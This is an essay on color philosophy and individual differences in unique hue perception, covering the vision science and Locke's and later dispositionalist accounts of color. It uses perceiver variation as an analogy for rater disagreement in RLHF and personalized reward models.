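# Color realism, color relationalism and perceiver variation as a model for quality that depends on the rater

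## Background: colors, raters and the question of whose response counts

Two people with normal color vision can look at the same green paint chip, side by side in the same good light, and one may call it pure green while the other calls it green with a little yellow in it. Both are looking carefully, and a second look doesn't change their answers. This is a case of perceiver variation, in which the same thing looks different to different perceivers, or to one perceiver at different times. Philosophers have mostly given four answers to the question of what color the chip really has: its color is a power to affect perceivers; it has no color; its color is a physical property that at least one of the two people misperceives; or it has one color for the first person and another for the second.

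A similar disagreement arises in the training of AI systems. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have failed a driving test for the third time and asks what to do. One answer sets out a practice plan, while another begins with sympathy and discusses practice later. Developers ask people to compare such answers, and two attentive people choose differently. Was one of them wrong, or is each answer better for the person who chose it? Some researchers now build systems that score answers separately for each user or group, and the fourth answer about color seems to explain what those scores measure. Whether it does depends on the details of both cases, and we begin with color.

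### From the surface to the look of it

A paint chip reflects part of the light that falls on it. The proportion it reflects at each wavelength is its reflectance, which an instrument can measure without anyone judging the color.

The reflected light then reaches three types of cone, the cells in the eye that serve color vision in daylight. They absorb light best at about 560, 530 and 425 nanometers (billionths of a meter), according to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*, and are labeled L, M and S for long, medium and short wavelengths. As *Sex and vision II* explains, a cone's response depends only on how fast it absorbs photons, so a dim light near its peak wavelength and a bright light far from it can have the same effect. Color vision therefore depends on comparing the responses of different cone types, which loses much of the information about the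 light. In a standard example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color*, light of 577 nanometers alone looks pure yellow, and so does an even mixture of 540 and 670 nanometers. Two physically different lights or surfaces that look the same to some observer form a metameric match. Because of such matches, nobody can work out a surface's reflectance from how it looks, and nothing in a list of reflectances identifies the yellow ones.

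Nerve cells in the retina compare the responses of the cones. Light at some wavelengths excites these cells and light at others inhibits them, so their output depends on the difference between L and M cone responses, or between S cone responses and those of the other two types. Vision scientists call these outputs opponent signals. The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering had proposed that all hues arise from two such oppositions, red against green and blue against yellow. That would explain the unique hues, which are reds, yellows, greens and blues that look free of any other hue, such as a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish. Orange is not unique, since it looks both reddish and yellowish. On Hering's theory, a person sees unique green when the red–green process leans toward green and the blue–yellow process is in balance.

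The cells' opponent axes turned out not to match the unique hues. Webster (2020), in *The Verriest Lecture*, describes one axis that runs from red to blue-green and another that runs from purple to yellow-green, with unique blue and unique yellow roughly midway between the two. Webster doubts that the unique hues are basic to color appearance. Even if they are not, people can still pick out a green with no blue or yellow in it, and the two people at the chip still pick different chips. Because of the mismatch, we cannot settle their argument by checking which of them is in the retinal state that goes with true unique green, since no such state is known. If such a state existed somewhere in the brain, each of them would presumably be in it, but while looking at a different chip.

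Both people are normal observers, meaning only that they pass the standard tests for color vision deficiency. Those tests detect, for example, the roughly 6% of men of European descent whose L and M cones have sensitivity peaks 12 nanometers apart or less, compared with the usual gap of about 25, as *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies* reports. The tests do not rank the people who pass, though their eyes differ considerably. Normal color vision is compatible with a wide range of ratios of L to M cones, according to *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*.

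### Primary and secondary qualities

The suspicion that colors are not quite in things goes back to the physics of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which explained how bodies behave by their shape, size, motion and number, without appealing to their color, taste or smell. Philosophers came to call the first group primary qualities and the second secondary qualities. Galileo thought that colors and tastes were mere names when applied to objects, and that they would vanish if living creatures did. John Locke, more cautiously, treated them as powers of objects to produce sensations.

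Primary qualities such as shape, like secondary qualities such as color, have a dependable link with how things look. A square tile looks square to normal people in good conditions, just as a red tile looks red to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these two truths to show that they need different explanations. One can define a square by its four equal sides and four right angles, without mentioning perceivers, and the tile looks square because it is square. With red, it is at least somewhat tempting to reverse the explanation and hold that being red consists in looking red to the right perceivers in the right conditions.

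*Into the Rabbit Hole*, an introduction to the metaphysics of color, compares the debate about color to the dispute in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro holds that an act is righteous because the gods love it, while Socrates holds that the gods love it because it is righteous. They could agree about which acts are righteous and still disagree about which fact explains the other. An objectivist about color sides with Socrates and holds that an object's color explains how people see it. Someone who thinks that color depends on a response sides with Euthyphro, with ordinary perceivers in place of the gods.

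### Raters, reward models and two kinds of approval

Euthyphro's question applies almost unchanged to AI training. A rater judges an AI's answers, and developers use those judgments to train or test the AI. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps. First, raters rank several answers to a prompt by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same answers, developers combine their rankings, for example by majority. They then use the results to build a reward model, which can score any answer the AI might produce. Finally, they adjust the AI to produce high-scoring answers more often.

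The reward model is usually a language model that developers have trained further on raters' choices, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes. If one answer scores higher than another, raters like those in the training data are more likely to prefer it. The score is easy to misread as the probability that the answer is correct. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), only the differences between scores are meaningful in the common type of reward model.

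Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer the practice plan. A reward model that fits these choices with one score per answer will rank the plan first for everyone, including people who resemble the other 40. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this assumes raters are interchangeable and conflicting choices are noisy observations of one truth. Sometimes the conflicts are noise, because raters get tired or instructions are unclear. But raters also have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends keeping and studying the resulting disagreements instead of treating them as mistakes. One way to keep them is to use a personalized reward model, whose score depends on the user or group as well as the answer.

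Whether that is an improvement depends on the role of a rater's approval, which is evidential if it is only a sign that the answer is good and constitutive if it makes the answer good. Approval of an answer about a tax deadline is evidential, because the deadline is the same whatever the rater thinks. Approval is close to constitutive when someone asks for a limerick purely for their own amusement and likes the second one better. It is hard to say what could make the second limerick better for that purpose, apart from their liking it more.

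Coyne draws a related distinction between raters as evidence and raters as an authority. Raters provide evidence through what they say, which matters if it reflects an independent standard. Their authority comes from who they are, typically a representative sample of the public, and it lets them settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer. Such authority is close to constitutive approval but differs from it, because a panel of raters could have the right to decide how a chatbot behaves and still be wrong about which answer is better, just as a jury's verdict can bind a court without making the accused guilty.

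The two kinds of approval can also occur together. A rater's reaction to a joke may be evidence of whether their community would find it offensive. If offensiveness is a matter of how the community reacts, the community's reaction constitutes the joke's offensiveness, and the rater's reaction is only evidence of it. Colors would work the same way if they were powers to look a certain way to normal people. How the chip looks to one person would be evidence of how it looks to normal people generally, which would constitute its color.

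Developers have to take a position here because it affects how they check their data. Agreement between raters is a sensible test of quality when raters report on facts, but Coyne argues that it is inappropriate when the aim is to record the spread of opinion or to let the raters decide.

Some raters only seem to disagree, because they are answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The remedy in such cases is to ask a clearer question rather than to give each rater a separate score. The two people who judged the driving-test answers may well have read the question differently in this way. Other raters have no settled preference. In the paper's tests on two datasets, leaving out highly inconsistent raters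 reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The chip is a cleaner case because "neither bluish nor yellowish" leaves less room for different readings and both people stand by their judgments.

### Neither, one or both

Suppose the two people looking at the chip mean the same thing and have looked carefully. Then both are right, only one is, or neither is. A person is right here if their perception is veridical, meaning that it presents the chip as it is.

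If two perceivers disagree about an object's color, eliminativism implies that neither is right, because it holds that no physical object has any color. Reflectance physicalism holds that colors are types of reflectance, which objects have whether or not anyone perceives them, so at most one perceiver is right, even if nobody ever finds out which. Relationalism holds that nothing is green as such, only green for a given perceiver in given circumstances, so both are right. Dispositionalism holds that a color is a power to look a certain way to suitable perceivers in suitable conditions. It favors one perceiver if only that one counts as suitable, and gives no clear verdict if both do.

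Some philosophers who are not relationalists also reach the third verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Color* (1997, revised 2024) mentions philosophers who think that an object has many colors at once, none of them relative to anybody, and that different perceivers are sensitive to different ones. Accepting the facts of variation does not commit anyone to a verdict. *Color Relationalism and Relativism* (Byrne and Hilbert 2017) acknowledges the variation that relationalists cite, but argues that relationalism faces insuperable problems.

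All three verdicts have a problem. If both people are right, the chip is pure green and yellowish green all over at the same time, which most people would call impossible. If only one is right, something should make that person's eyes the better guide, but there is no obvious candidate. If neither is right because nothing has a color, then every visual experience is partly an illusion, since people see everything as colored.

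*Into the Rabbit Hole* distinguishes the question of whether there is a fact about the chip's color from the question of whether anyone can tell whose experience is veridical. If one person thinks the animal in the garden was a dog and another thinks it was a bobcat, at least one of them is mistaken, even if the animal has gone and nobody will ever know what it was. Similarly, being unable to tell who is right about the chip does not by itself show that nobody is.

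Still, everyone knows what would have settled the question about the dog, and the same is true of questions about shape. Two people who disagree about whether a tile is square can measure its sides and angles. If they disagree about whether a lemon is pure yellow or slightly greenish, they can look again, change the lamp or ask a third person, all of which only add more looking. They can measure the lemon's reflectance with an instrument, but the measurement won't settle whether that reflectance is pure yellow.

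Color is the usual test case for properties that seem to depend on a response, largely because it looks as much a part of a lemon's surface as shape does, yet only sight detects it. Pain is too easy a case, since hardly anyone thinks there is pain in the pin. Shape is too easy for the opposite reason, since hardly anyone doubts that it belongs to the object. Temperature falls in between. Water at 65 degrees Fahrenheit may feel cold to one bather and tepid to another, and a thermometer cannot settle which of them feels it correctly, but neither concludes that the water has no temperature. One of the main disagreements among philosophers is whether anything plays the role for color that a thermometer plays for temperature.

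People also broadly agree about color but persistently disagree over the details. Two people who agree that a folder is red may never agree on which shade of red contains no yellow. Common sense is not much help in interpreting this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments, discussed by Adams and Hansen in 2020, that tested whether ordinary people think of color as relative to perceivers or as belonging to the object alone, and the participants split about evenly.

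## How much people with normal vision differ in the colors they see

The disagreement about the green chip would matter little if such disagreements were rare, or if each person's judgment changed from day to day. Vision scientists have measured these disagreements for more than half a century, mostly by asking people with normal color vision to pick out the unique hues.

### Measuring a unique hue

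The most direct way to measure these differences is to vary a light until it looks pure to each observer. Schmidt (2015), in *Representation of color in the human retina*, lit a small disk in a dark room with a narrow band of wavelengths. An observer looking for unique green said whether the light looked too blue or too yellow, and the wavelength then shifted the other way. It soon moved back and forth around the point where the answers flipped. Each sequence ended after ten reversals, and Schmidt averaged the last five. Two sequences ran at once, shuffled together so that observers couldn't easily follow either. Each session gave six sequences per hue, so one person's "setting" is an average of many small decisions. Schmidt discarded the first session as practice.

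Most things people look at are less vivid than single-wavelength light, so Webster, Miyahara and colleagues (2000), in *Variations in normal color vision. II. Unique hues*, used softer colors on a monitor. Observers looked at a gray field for three minutes and then judged flashes lasting about a quarter of a second, each followed by three seconds of gray. A monitor color has no single wavelength, so researchers give its position on a circle of hues, in degrees, or its dominant wavelength, the wavelength that would match it when mixed with white light.

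Other experimenters ask observers to choose from a set of samples. In *Variations in normal color vision. III. Unique hues* (2002), observers first chose the best example of each color from 320 chips of the Munsell system, a standard set of samples arranged by hue, lightness and saturation. They then saw 24 printed circles that ran, for example, from greenish yellow to reddish yellow, and picked the one that looked neither greenish nor reddish. Each sheet came in three versions that started at different points in the range, so that the experimenters could detect anyone who was choosing by position on the page rather than by color. Hinks and colleagues (2007) had observers choose from 40 Munsell chips of equal lightness and saturation under simulated daylight.

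In Schmidt's hue cancellation experiment, three observers added some of their own unique yellow or unique blue to each of a series of test lights until the result looked neither blue nor yellow. A bluish green needs yellow light to cancel the blue, and a yellowish green needs blue light to cancel the yellow. The wavelength that needs neither is the observer's unique green.

In hue scaling, people describe the colors they are shown instead of picking out a pure one. In *Variations in normal color vision. IV. Binary hues and hue scaling*, Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005) showed people 24 colors from around the hue circle and had them describe each with at least five presses on buttons for red, green, blue and yellow. Someone might describe a reddish orange with three presses of red and two of yellow. Unique green is the hue at which people switch from pressing blue to pressing yellow.

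The numbers from these methods are not interchangeable. In *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*, Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014) list average unique greens from earlier studies that range from 498 nanometers, measured with Munsell chips, to 549, measured on a monitor. Their own experiments gave 529 in Cambridge and 542 in San Diego. The choice of samples also affects the result. In *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices*, people's choices for all four unique hues shifted toward the more saturated samples. If two people's unique greens were measured in different laboratories, a difference between the numbers therefore doesn't show that the two people see differently.

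### The spread between people

In 1968 Hurvich and colleagues reported which spectral light each of 50 people with normal color vision chose as unique green. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* reproduces the counts from a table by the philosopher Ned Block. The choices ranged from 490 to 517 nanometers, and only 15 people chose the most popular wavelength, 503. But 38 of the 50 chose wavelengths between 500 and 507, so two people picked at random would usually differ by much less than the full range.

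*Variability in Unique Hue Selection* (Kuehni 2004) compares ten experiments with nearly 600 observers in total. Six used spectral lights, two used monitors and two used chips. Choices of unique green varied most with both lights and chips, followed by red. With spectral lights, the same wavelength could be unique blue to one person and unique green to another, or unique green to one and unique yellow to another. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* gives Kuehni's ranges as 458 to 495 nanometers for blue, 490 to 555 for green and 544 to 594 for yellow.

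Pooling experiments mixes differences between people with differences between methods, so I would not lean on the outer limits of those ranges.

Even so, people's choices for different color names do overlap. Malkoc and colleagues tested 73 people on the same equipment. Some people chose a best orange that others chose as the best red, and others chose a best orange that someone else called yellow.

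People's color choices usually vary less when they are tested with chips. In *Determination of unique hues using munsell color chips* (Kuehni, 2001), 40 observers chose from Munsell chips, and the standard deviation of their choices was less than one step on a circle of 40 hues. A step of that size is still easy to see, however. In Kuehni's later comparison, chips did not narrow the range for green.

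Webster and colleagues measured all four unique hues in 51 people. Settings for pure yellow ranged from 570 to 580 nanometers, blue from 465 to 486 and green from 491 to 562. On the hue circle, settings for red spanned about 20 degrees and those for green about 60. Surprisingly, a person's settings for different hues were almost unrelated, and none of the correlations reached significance. Someone whose pure yellow is redder than average is no more likely than anyone else to have an unusual blue.

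A person can be average for yellow and extreme for green, so there is no obvious set of typical observers whose eyes could settle every case. The case for calling one of the two people wrong about the chip might seem stronger if that person saw every hue shifted in the same direction, as if through a tinted filter.

### Steady differences and unsteady judgments

If one person's settings vary as much from day to day as settings vary across a whole group, the variation in the group may not reflect any lasting differences between people. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen tested for this by having 50 people choose each hue ten times in each of two sessions, 3 to 10 days apart. The table compares the variance between one person's two sessions with the variance between people, in squared degrees on the hue circle. It includes four mixed hues, such as an orange that is neither too red nor too yellow.

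| Hue | Same person, two sessions | Different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 56.4 | 244.5 | 0.23 |
| Yellow | 20.4 | 51.5 | 0.40 |
| Green | 52.3 | 149.9 | 0.35 |
| Blue | 19.0 | 21.6 | 0.88 |
| Orange | 12.8 | 33.0 | 0.39 |
| Yellow-green | 87.1 | 167.8 | 0.52 |
| Blue-green | 87.1 | 146.1 | 0.60 |
| Purple | 72.0 | 183.6 | 0.39 |

For red and green, judgments vary far more between people than they do from trial to trial for one person, but for blue they vary only slightly more. The figures for different people still include some measurement error, because a finite number of trials can only estimate a person's true average, so the real ratios are probably somewhat higher.

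Webster and colleagues retested 31 of their observers on another day. The two days' settings correlated at 0.88 for yellow and blue and 0.80 for red, but only 0.44 for green. Some of the wide range in unique green therefore comes from observers' inconsistency, but not all of it, because unique green still ranged from 504 to 560 nanometers among the 26 most consistent observers.

Emery and Webster (2019), in *Individual differences and their implications for color perception*, describe a hue-scaling experiment in which 26 people scaled 36 colors. The differences between people were consistently larger than the differences between one person's trials. In 2025, *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* reported that people were similarly consistent in which hues they judged warmest and coolest. Across three levels of brightness, a person's warmest hue correlated at 0.93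 on average and the coolest at 0.89, although one of the two boundaries between warm and cool was much less stable.

A person's place in the group seems fairly stable from day to day under one light, but less stable when the light changes. In the 2002 study, students made settings in shaded daylight and under an incandescent bulb, and the correlations between their settings under the two lights were often weak.

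### Individuals and populations

That study mainly compared populations. Its 349 observers included students and silk merchants in Chennai, farmers in Tamil Nadu and Maharashtra, and students in Reno, Nevada. Most differences between the groups' averages were small compared with the variation within each group, though many were statistically significant.

Yellow was the clearest exception. On the Munsell chips, the average yellows of the Reno students and the silk merchants were about one chip apart, more than the standard deviation within the groups. Of the Reno students, 37% chose a greener chip than the most popular one and 3% chose a more orange one. Of the 70 silk merchants, nobody chose a greener chip and 49% chose a more orange one. The difference between the Reno and Chennai students persisted both outdoors and under the same kind of bulb, so the light at the test sites doesn't explain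 it. Two of the researchers also made their own settings at the sites, and these did not follow the local averages.

Even so, nationality is a poor guide to these differences. The Maharashtran farmers tended to resemble the students in Nevada more than they resembled people in Tamil Nadu. Although individuals differ greatly on green, the groups differed less on it than on yellow or blue, apart from one group of farmers. Male and female students had the same averages, within error, but among the 40 people who chose color chips in Kuehni's study, men and women differed somewhat.

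Color naming shows a similar pattern. Emery and Webster cite Lindsey and Brown's reanalysis of the World Color Survey, a large collection of color names from unwritten languages. In the reanalysis, two speakers of different languages often named colors more alike than two speakers of the same language did. Knowing a person's country or language would help rather little in predicting which chip they would call pure green.

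### Lenses, pigments and cones

The lens and the macular pigment, which covers the center of the retina, absorb short-wavelength light before it reaches the cones, and both are denser in some people than in others. The pigments inside the cones also vary slightly in the wavelengths they absorb best. Any of these differences could change the mixture of cone signals that a color chip produces.

Webster and colleagues calculated which colors people would pick as pure if everyone's brain applied the same fixed rule to those signals. They used the cone sensitivities of 49 people, which they reconstructed from an older color-matching study. The calculated spread was fairly close to the measured one for yellow, blue and green, but for red it was 2 degrees, compared with a measured 20. The rule also implied that a person's choices of pure hues should be strongly correlated, at 0.99 for yellow and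 blue and −0.93 for yellow and green. The measured correlations were −0.24 and −0.22.

They then tried the opposite assumption, that people learn to see the same natural surfaces as pure and disagree only about the artificial spectra of a monitor. This predicted a spread of about 7 degrees per hue, which is far too little, and it still linked yellow closely to blue.

The visual system also seems to correct for filters within the eye. Macular pigment is much denser at the center of gaze than 8 degrees to the side, yet the nine observers in *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery* chose nearly the same hues in both places. The lens changes with age, but *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span*, which tested 185 people between 18 and 75, found evidence that the visual system compensates for this too. If the brain can cancel most of a filter's effect, differences in filters are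 a poor explanation of why two people disagree about a color.

The ratio of L to M cones is a more promising candidate, since it ranges from about 1:1 to 16:1 among people with normal vision. According to *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*, unique yellow should depend strongly on this ratio if the brain compares L and M signals with a fixed internal reference, but hardly at all if the brain calibrates itself to the surroundings. Most evidence favors calibration, because people with very different ratios choose similar yellows.

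Schmidt argued that green is different because M cones add to the blue signal along with S cones, so someone with many M cones needs a longer wavelength to see a green with no blue in it. Schmidt estimated the cone ratios of 14 people from genetic tests and electrical recordings of the eye. The percentage of M cones accounted for 51% of the variance in unique green but was not significantly related to unique yellow. People with lighter irises also chose shorter-wavelength greens, but when Schmidt analyzed iris color, macular pigment and cones together, only the cones made a significant contribution.

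The 51% is very uncertain because it comes from only 14 people, and a conventional 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 81%. Some evidence from outside the sample also fits Schmidt's preferred model poorly. The model predicts long-wavelength unique greens for women who carry a gene for one type of red–green deficiency, because they typically have about 75% M cones. But in two small studies that Schmidt cites, seven of eight such women had unique greens below 510 nanometers. Webster and colleagues mention a patient with no L cones whose green and blue settings were within normal limits. They also compared six observers and found no relation between hue settings and sensitivity to the signals that compare cone types.

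The lack of correlation between hues is strong evidence against filters as the cause, but weaker evidence against cone ratio. In Schmidt's model, cone ratio shifts unique green but barely affects unique yellow, so the two should vary more or less independently. The experiments also used different stimuli, spectral lights in one case and less saturated monitor colors in the other. Cone ratio may well contribute to differences in unique green, at least for spectral lights, but it has not explained the differences in other hues.

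Newer experiments can examine the cones directly. In 2025, *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming* reported that the local mixture of cones affects the color names people give to very small spots of light. This mixture varies within one eye because cones are unevenly scattered. However, a paint chip covers many cones, so the effect may not occur at that size.

### Learning and the brain

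Experience might explain the differences if the eye doesn't. The visual systems of people who grow up among green foliage may adapt to a different range of colors than those of people who grow up in dry country. But this kind of adaptation should shift several hues at once, and experimenters don't find that.

Emery and Webster suggest that people may learn each color category separately. When researchers analyzed the hue-scaling data for common sources of variation, they found about seven, each affecting a narrow part of the hue circle. If people differed only in a red–green and a blue–yellow process, we would expect two. Separate learning would explain why a person's yellow does not predict their blue, but nobody has yet identified the experiences that would give one person a bluer green than another. The 2025 study of warm and cool colors still calls the basis of individual differences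 poorly understood.

A 2026 study, *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding*, compared hue scaling with electrical responses from the visual cortex. Perceived hue changes quickly in some parts of the hue circle and slowly in others, and the average scaling data predicted the general pattern of the cortical responses. Early cortical activity therefore seems to reflect something in people's hue reports. Because the prediction came from an average, it doesn't show whether two people who disagree about green also differ in their cortical responses.

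### Whether unique hues are special

Malkoc and colleagues found that people agree no better about the unique hues than about mixtures such as orange, although one would expect them to if the unique hues were basic, as Hering held. People's choices varied least for blue-green, the border between blue and green, with a range of about 27 degrees on the hue circle, compared with 44 for the best example of green and 59 for the best example of blue. The exact ranking depends on how one measures distance between colors, but the unique hues as a group still showed no greater agreement in a second color space, designed to make equal distances look roughly equal. The researchers also could not predict a person's choice of orange from that person's choices of red and yellow.

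Individuals aren't more consistent about unique hues than about mixed ones either. In the table above, the average ratio is about 0.47 for the unique hues and about the same for the mixed ones. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen also adjusted for people distinguishing colors more finely in some parts of the hue circle than in others. After this adjustment, people were more consistent than expected about orange and, in the first experiment, less consistent than expected about red. The second experiment, with 58 other people, again didn't find a difference between unique and mixed hues.

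Some evidence supports the other side. Danilova and Mollon, in *Is discrimination enhanced at a category boundary?*, report from earlier work that people distinguish colors especially well along the line of unique blues and yellows, where reddish colors give way to greenish ones. They did not find the same advantage at unique green, the hue that matters most in the debate about perceiver variation.

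That debate does not depend on unique hues having a special status. Two people can disagree about which orange is neither too red nor too yellow, and the same question arises about who is right. A more serious problem is that people may not share a standard of purity. In *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, only 55 of 173 inexperienced observers picked exactly four colored papers as having a unique hue, and the others picked anywhere from none to nine. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of the criterion. Even when asked for a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish, people could differ in how much blue they tolerate before they call a green bluish.

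Color matching avoids this difficulty because it needs no color words. Emery and Webster point out that two lights can look identical to one normal observer and different to another, and that differences in the eye's filters and cone pigments explain much of this variation. Matching therefore shows that normal observers differ in what they see, not just in how they use color words. It does not show that all the variation in unique green comes from differences in what people see, because the differences in the eye that affect people's matches poorly predict which green they will call pure.

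## Locke's account: color as a power to affect perceivers

One way to keep color in a chip that affects two normal observers differently is to identify the color with the chip's power to affect them. This view goes back to John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke uses "idea" for whatever the mind perceives in itself, and "quality" for a body's power to produce an idea. A snowball can produce in us the ideas of white, cold and round, and its powers to do so are qualities.

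By this definition roundness is a power too, so calling color a power does not yet distinguish it from shape. For Locke, though, shape is also more than a power. If we divide a grain of wheat until the pieces are too small to see, each piece still has a shape and takes up space. Colors, sounds and tastes are only powers that objects have because of the size, shape, texture and motion of their tiny parts. Locke compares them to the sun's power to bleach wax. Nobody thinks the whiteness of the wax was in the sun, and Locke holds that the light and warmth we feel are likewise in the sun only as powers.

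Locke also claims that our ideas of shape resemble the shapes of bodies, whereas nothing in a body resembles our idea of blue. This goes beyond the claim about powers, because a violet could have both a power to make us see blue and a blueness exactly like what we see. Locke thinks it has only the power, and that the idea of blue is no more like the violet's particles than pain is like the steel that cuts us.

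### What Locke's examples prove

Locke's example is a piece of porphyry, a hard stone, with red and white parts. It stops producing the ideas of red and white in the dark and produces them again when the light returns. Since the stone itself has not changed, Locke argues that the redness we see cannot be in it. But the example shows only that a color's appearance can come and go without any change in the object. Someone who thinks the red is in the stone can reply that it is still there in the dark, where nobody can see it. Locke himself does not conclude that the stone loses its shape in the dark, though nobody can see that either.

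Pounding an almond turns its clear white color dirty and its sweet taste oily. A pestle can only rearrange the almond's parts, so its color must depend on how they are arranged. That seems right, but a reflectance physicalist can agree, because pounding also changes how the almond reflects light. So the example gives us no reason to define color in terms of perceivers.

Locke's example of the lukewarm water is the closest to the case of the chip. The same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, and Locke thinks it could not really be both. He explains in the *Essay* that the water's particles move faster than those in one hand and slower than those in the other, so the water speeds up the motion in one hand and slows it in the other. This shows that a sensation can depend on the state of the perceiver as well as on the object, even when nothing is wrong with the perceiver.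 But the explanation assumes that the water's particles have a definite motion of their own. A reader could reasonably conclude that the water's temperature is that motion, and that hands measure it poorly because they register only the difference between themselves and the water.

Locke also compares color with pain. Manna, a sweet plant sap once used as a laxative, looks white and can cause stomach ache. Locke asks why people think the whiteness is in the manna when they agree that the ache is not. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, discuss a similar comparison between red patches and stinging leaves, and their reply also applies to manna. If you feel a sting in your pocket and find only fluff, you don't think that the fluff felt painful. If you seem to see something red in the pocket, you can ask whether it really is red. The red looks like a property of an object,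 but the pain doesn't feel like a property of the fluff. This answers Locke's question about why people treat the two differently, though it doesn't show that the manna is white.

### Whether Locke's objects have colors

Locke says both that colors are powers in objects and that porphyry has no color in the dark. These claims seem to conflict, since objects usually keep their powers even when nothing triggers them, as a vase is fragile before anyone drops it.

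In *Secondary Qualities as Dispositions*, Rockwood (2021) reports that Matthew Stuart, Samuel Rickless and Robert Pasnau take the porphyry passage as evidence that Locke's colors are not dispositions. On Stuart's reading, an object has a color only while someone perceives it. Edwin Curley and E. J. Lowe think that Locke's colors are dispositions and that Locke was inconsistent. Rockwood sees no inconsistency. Locke says that the stone's colors vanish, but he immediately explains that the stone no longer produces the ideas in us, and he says in the same passage that it keeps the texture that can produce them "both night and day".

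Rockwood's better argument concerns gold. Locke makes yellow part of the definition of gold, so on Stuart's reading a gold ring stops being gold when its owner shuts it in a drawer. Stuart accepts this consequence. But Locke's definition also requires gold to be malleable and to survive fire unconsumed. Gold displays malleability only when solid and, as Rockwood understands it, the power to survive fire only when liquid. If objects had powers only while exercising them, nothing could have both powers at once, so nothing could ever be gold.

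Other readers take Locke to deny that objects are colored at all. Byrne and Hilbert call him arguably an eliminativist, and McGinn, in *Colors and Powers*, holds that Locke's colors are projections of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a dual position, on which objects lack the colors people ordinarily think they have but do have powers to produce color experiences. This position fits the text best. Locke admits that he sometimes uses "idea" for the quality in the object, and he explains, in a passage that Rockwood quotes, that secondary qualities are in things only as powers. His porphyry is therefore never red if "red" means what we are aware of when we see red, but it is red even at night if "red" means the power to make us see red.

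Whether Locke thinks an object has only one color matters more to the disagreement over the chip. Snow looks white at noon and may look pink at sunset. Stuart argues that it must have both colors, because Locke holds that all simple ideas, including those of color, agree with the reality of things. Rockwood replies that Locke makes white part of the definition of snow, and describes gold's yellow as a power to produce that idea "when placed in a due light". But even if Rockwood is right, Locke specifies only the light, which doesn't settle which of the two people sees the chip's real color.

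### The modern formula

Modern dispositionalists also specify the perceiver. They hold that something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal perceivers in normal conditions. Roberts (2013), in *Parsing the rainbow*, calls this the modern version of Locke's view. The modern version implies that tomatoes stay red when nobody is looking at them, and it allows perceivers to be mistaken about color. A white patch under a green spotlight looks green but is not green, because it would not look green in ordinary light.

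Colin McGinn defended this view in *The Subjective View* (1983) and called it a conceptual truth that something is red if and only if it seems red in standard cases. Byrne and Hilbert find that hard to believe, because many philosophers, including Descartes, Hume and Kant, have thought that objects are disposed to look colored but are not colored. It isn't plausible that all of them misunderstood color words. They conclude that the formula might be true but that nobody can establish it just by thinking about what the words mean.

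Christopher Peacocke, also in 1983, tried to describe the experience without using the word "red", partly because defining red by "looks red" seems circular. He proposed that seeing a tomato gives a region of one's visual field a property called red′ (pronounced "red prime"), which is not itself a color. On his account, a red object is one that would normally cause this property in normal humans. Byrne and Hilbert doubt that there is any such property. When they attend to the region where a red poker chip appears, the only relevant property they find is the color red.

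McGinn later gave up the view that colors are dispositions. One of his objections, in *Colors and Powers Again*, is that the brain also has the power to produce sensations of red, as it does in hallucinations, so on that view it would have to be red. This is a problem for Locke's definition more than for the modern formula, because a brain that causes a hallucination of red does not look red to anyone.

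### Johnston's core beliefs

Mark Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992), defends dispositionalism by asking which beliefs about color we could not give up without losing the subject. We can find out that we were wrong about a peripheral belief and still be talking about color. If the core beliefs were false, it would be hard to say what they were false of. Johnston lists five core beliefs, using canary yellow as the example:

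- Paradigms: some of the things we take to be standard examples of canary yellow, such as some canaries, are canary yellow.
- Explanation: the fact that a thing is canary yellow sometimes causes us to see it that way.
- Unity: canary yellow has its own place among the shades. For example, it is less similar to the blues than they are to one another.
- Perceptual availability: looking at a thing, together with the ordinary background beliefs that inform perception, can justify us in believing that it is canary yellow.
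- Revelation: a standard experience of canary yellow fully reveals what canary yellow is.

Johnston argues that no property satisfies all five, and gives up Revelation. He thinks sensory experience gives us information about its causes without revealing their nature, much as a person receiving Morse code can understand the message without learning anything about what the sender is like. If so, Explanation and Revelation conflict, because colors cannot both cause our experience (Explanation) and have everything essential about them shown in it (Revelation).

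Johnston thinks the disposition to look canary yellow satisfies the other four beliefs. He therefore says that the world is not colored if we speak "ever so inclusively", insisting on every core belief, but is colored if we speak "more or less inclusively". Giving up Revelation may be a smaller loss than it seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Revelation is probably not an ordinary belief and seems more like something a philosopher would come up with.

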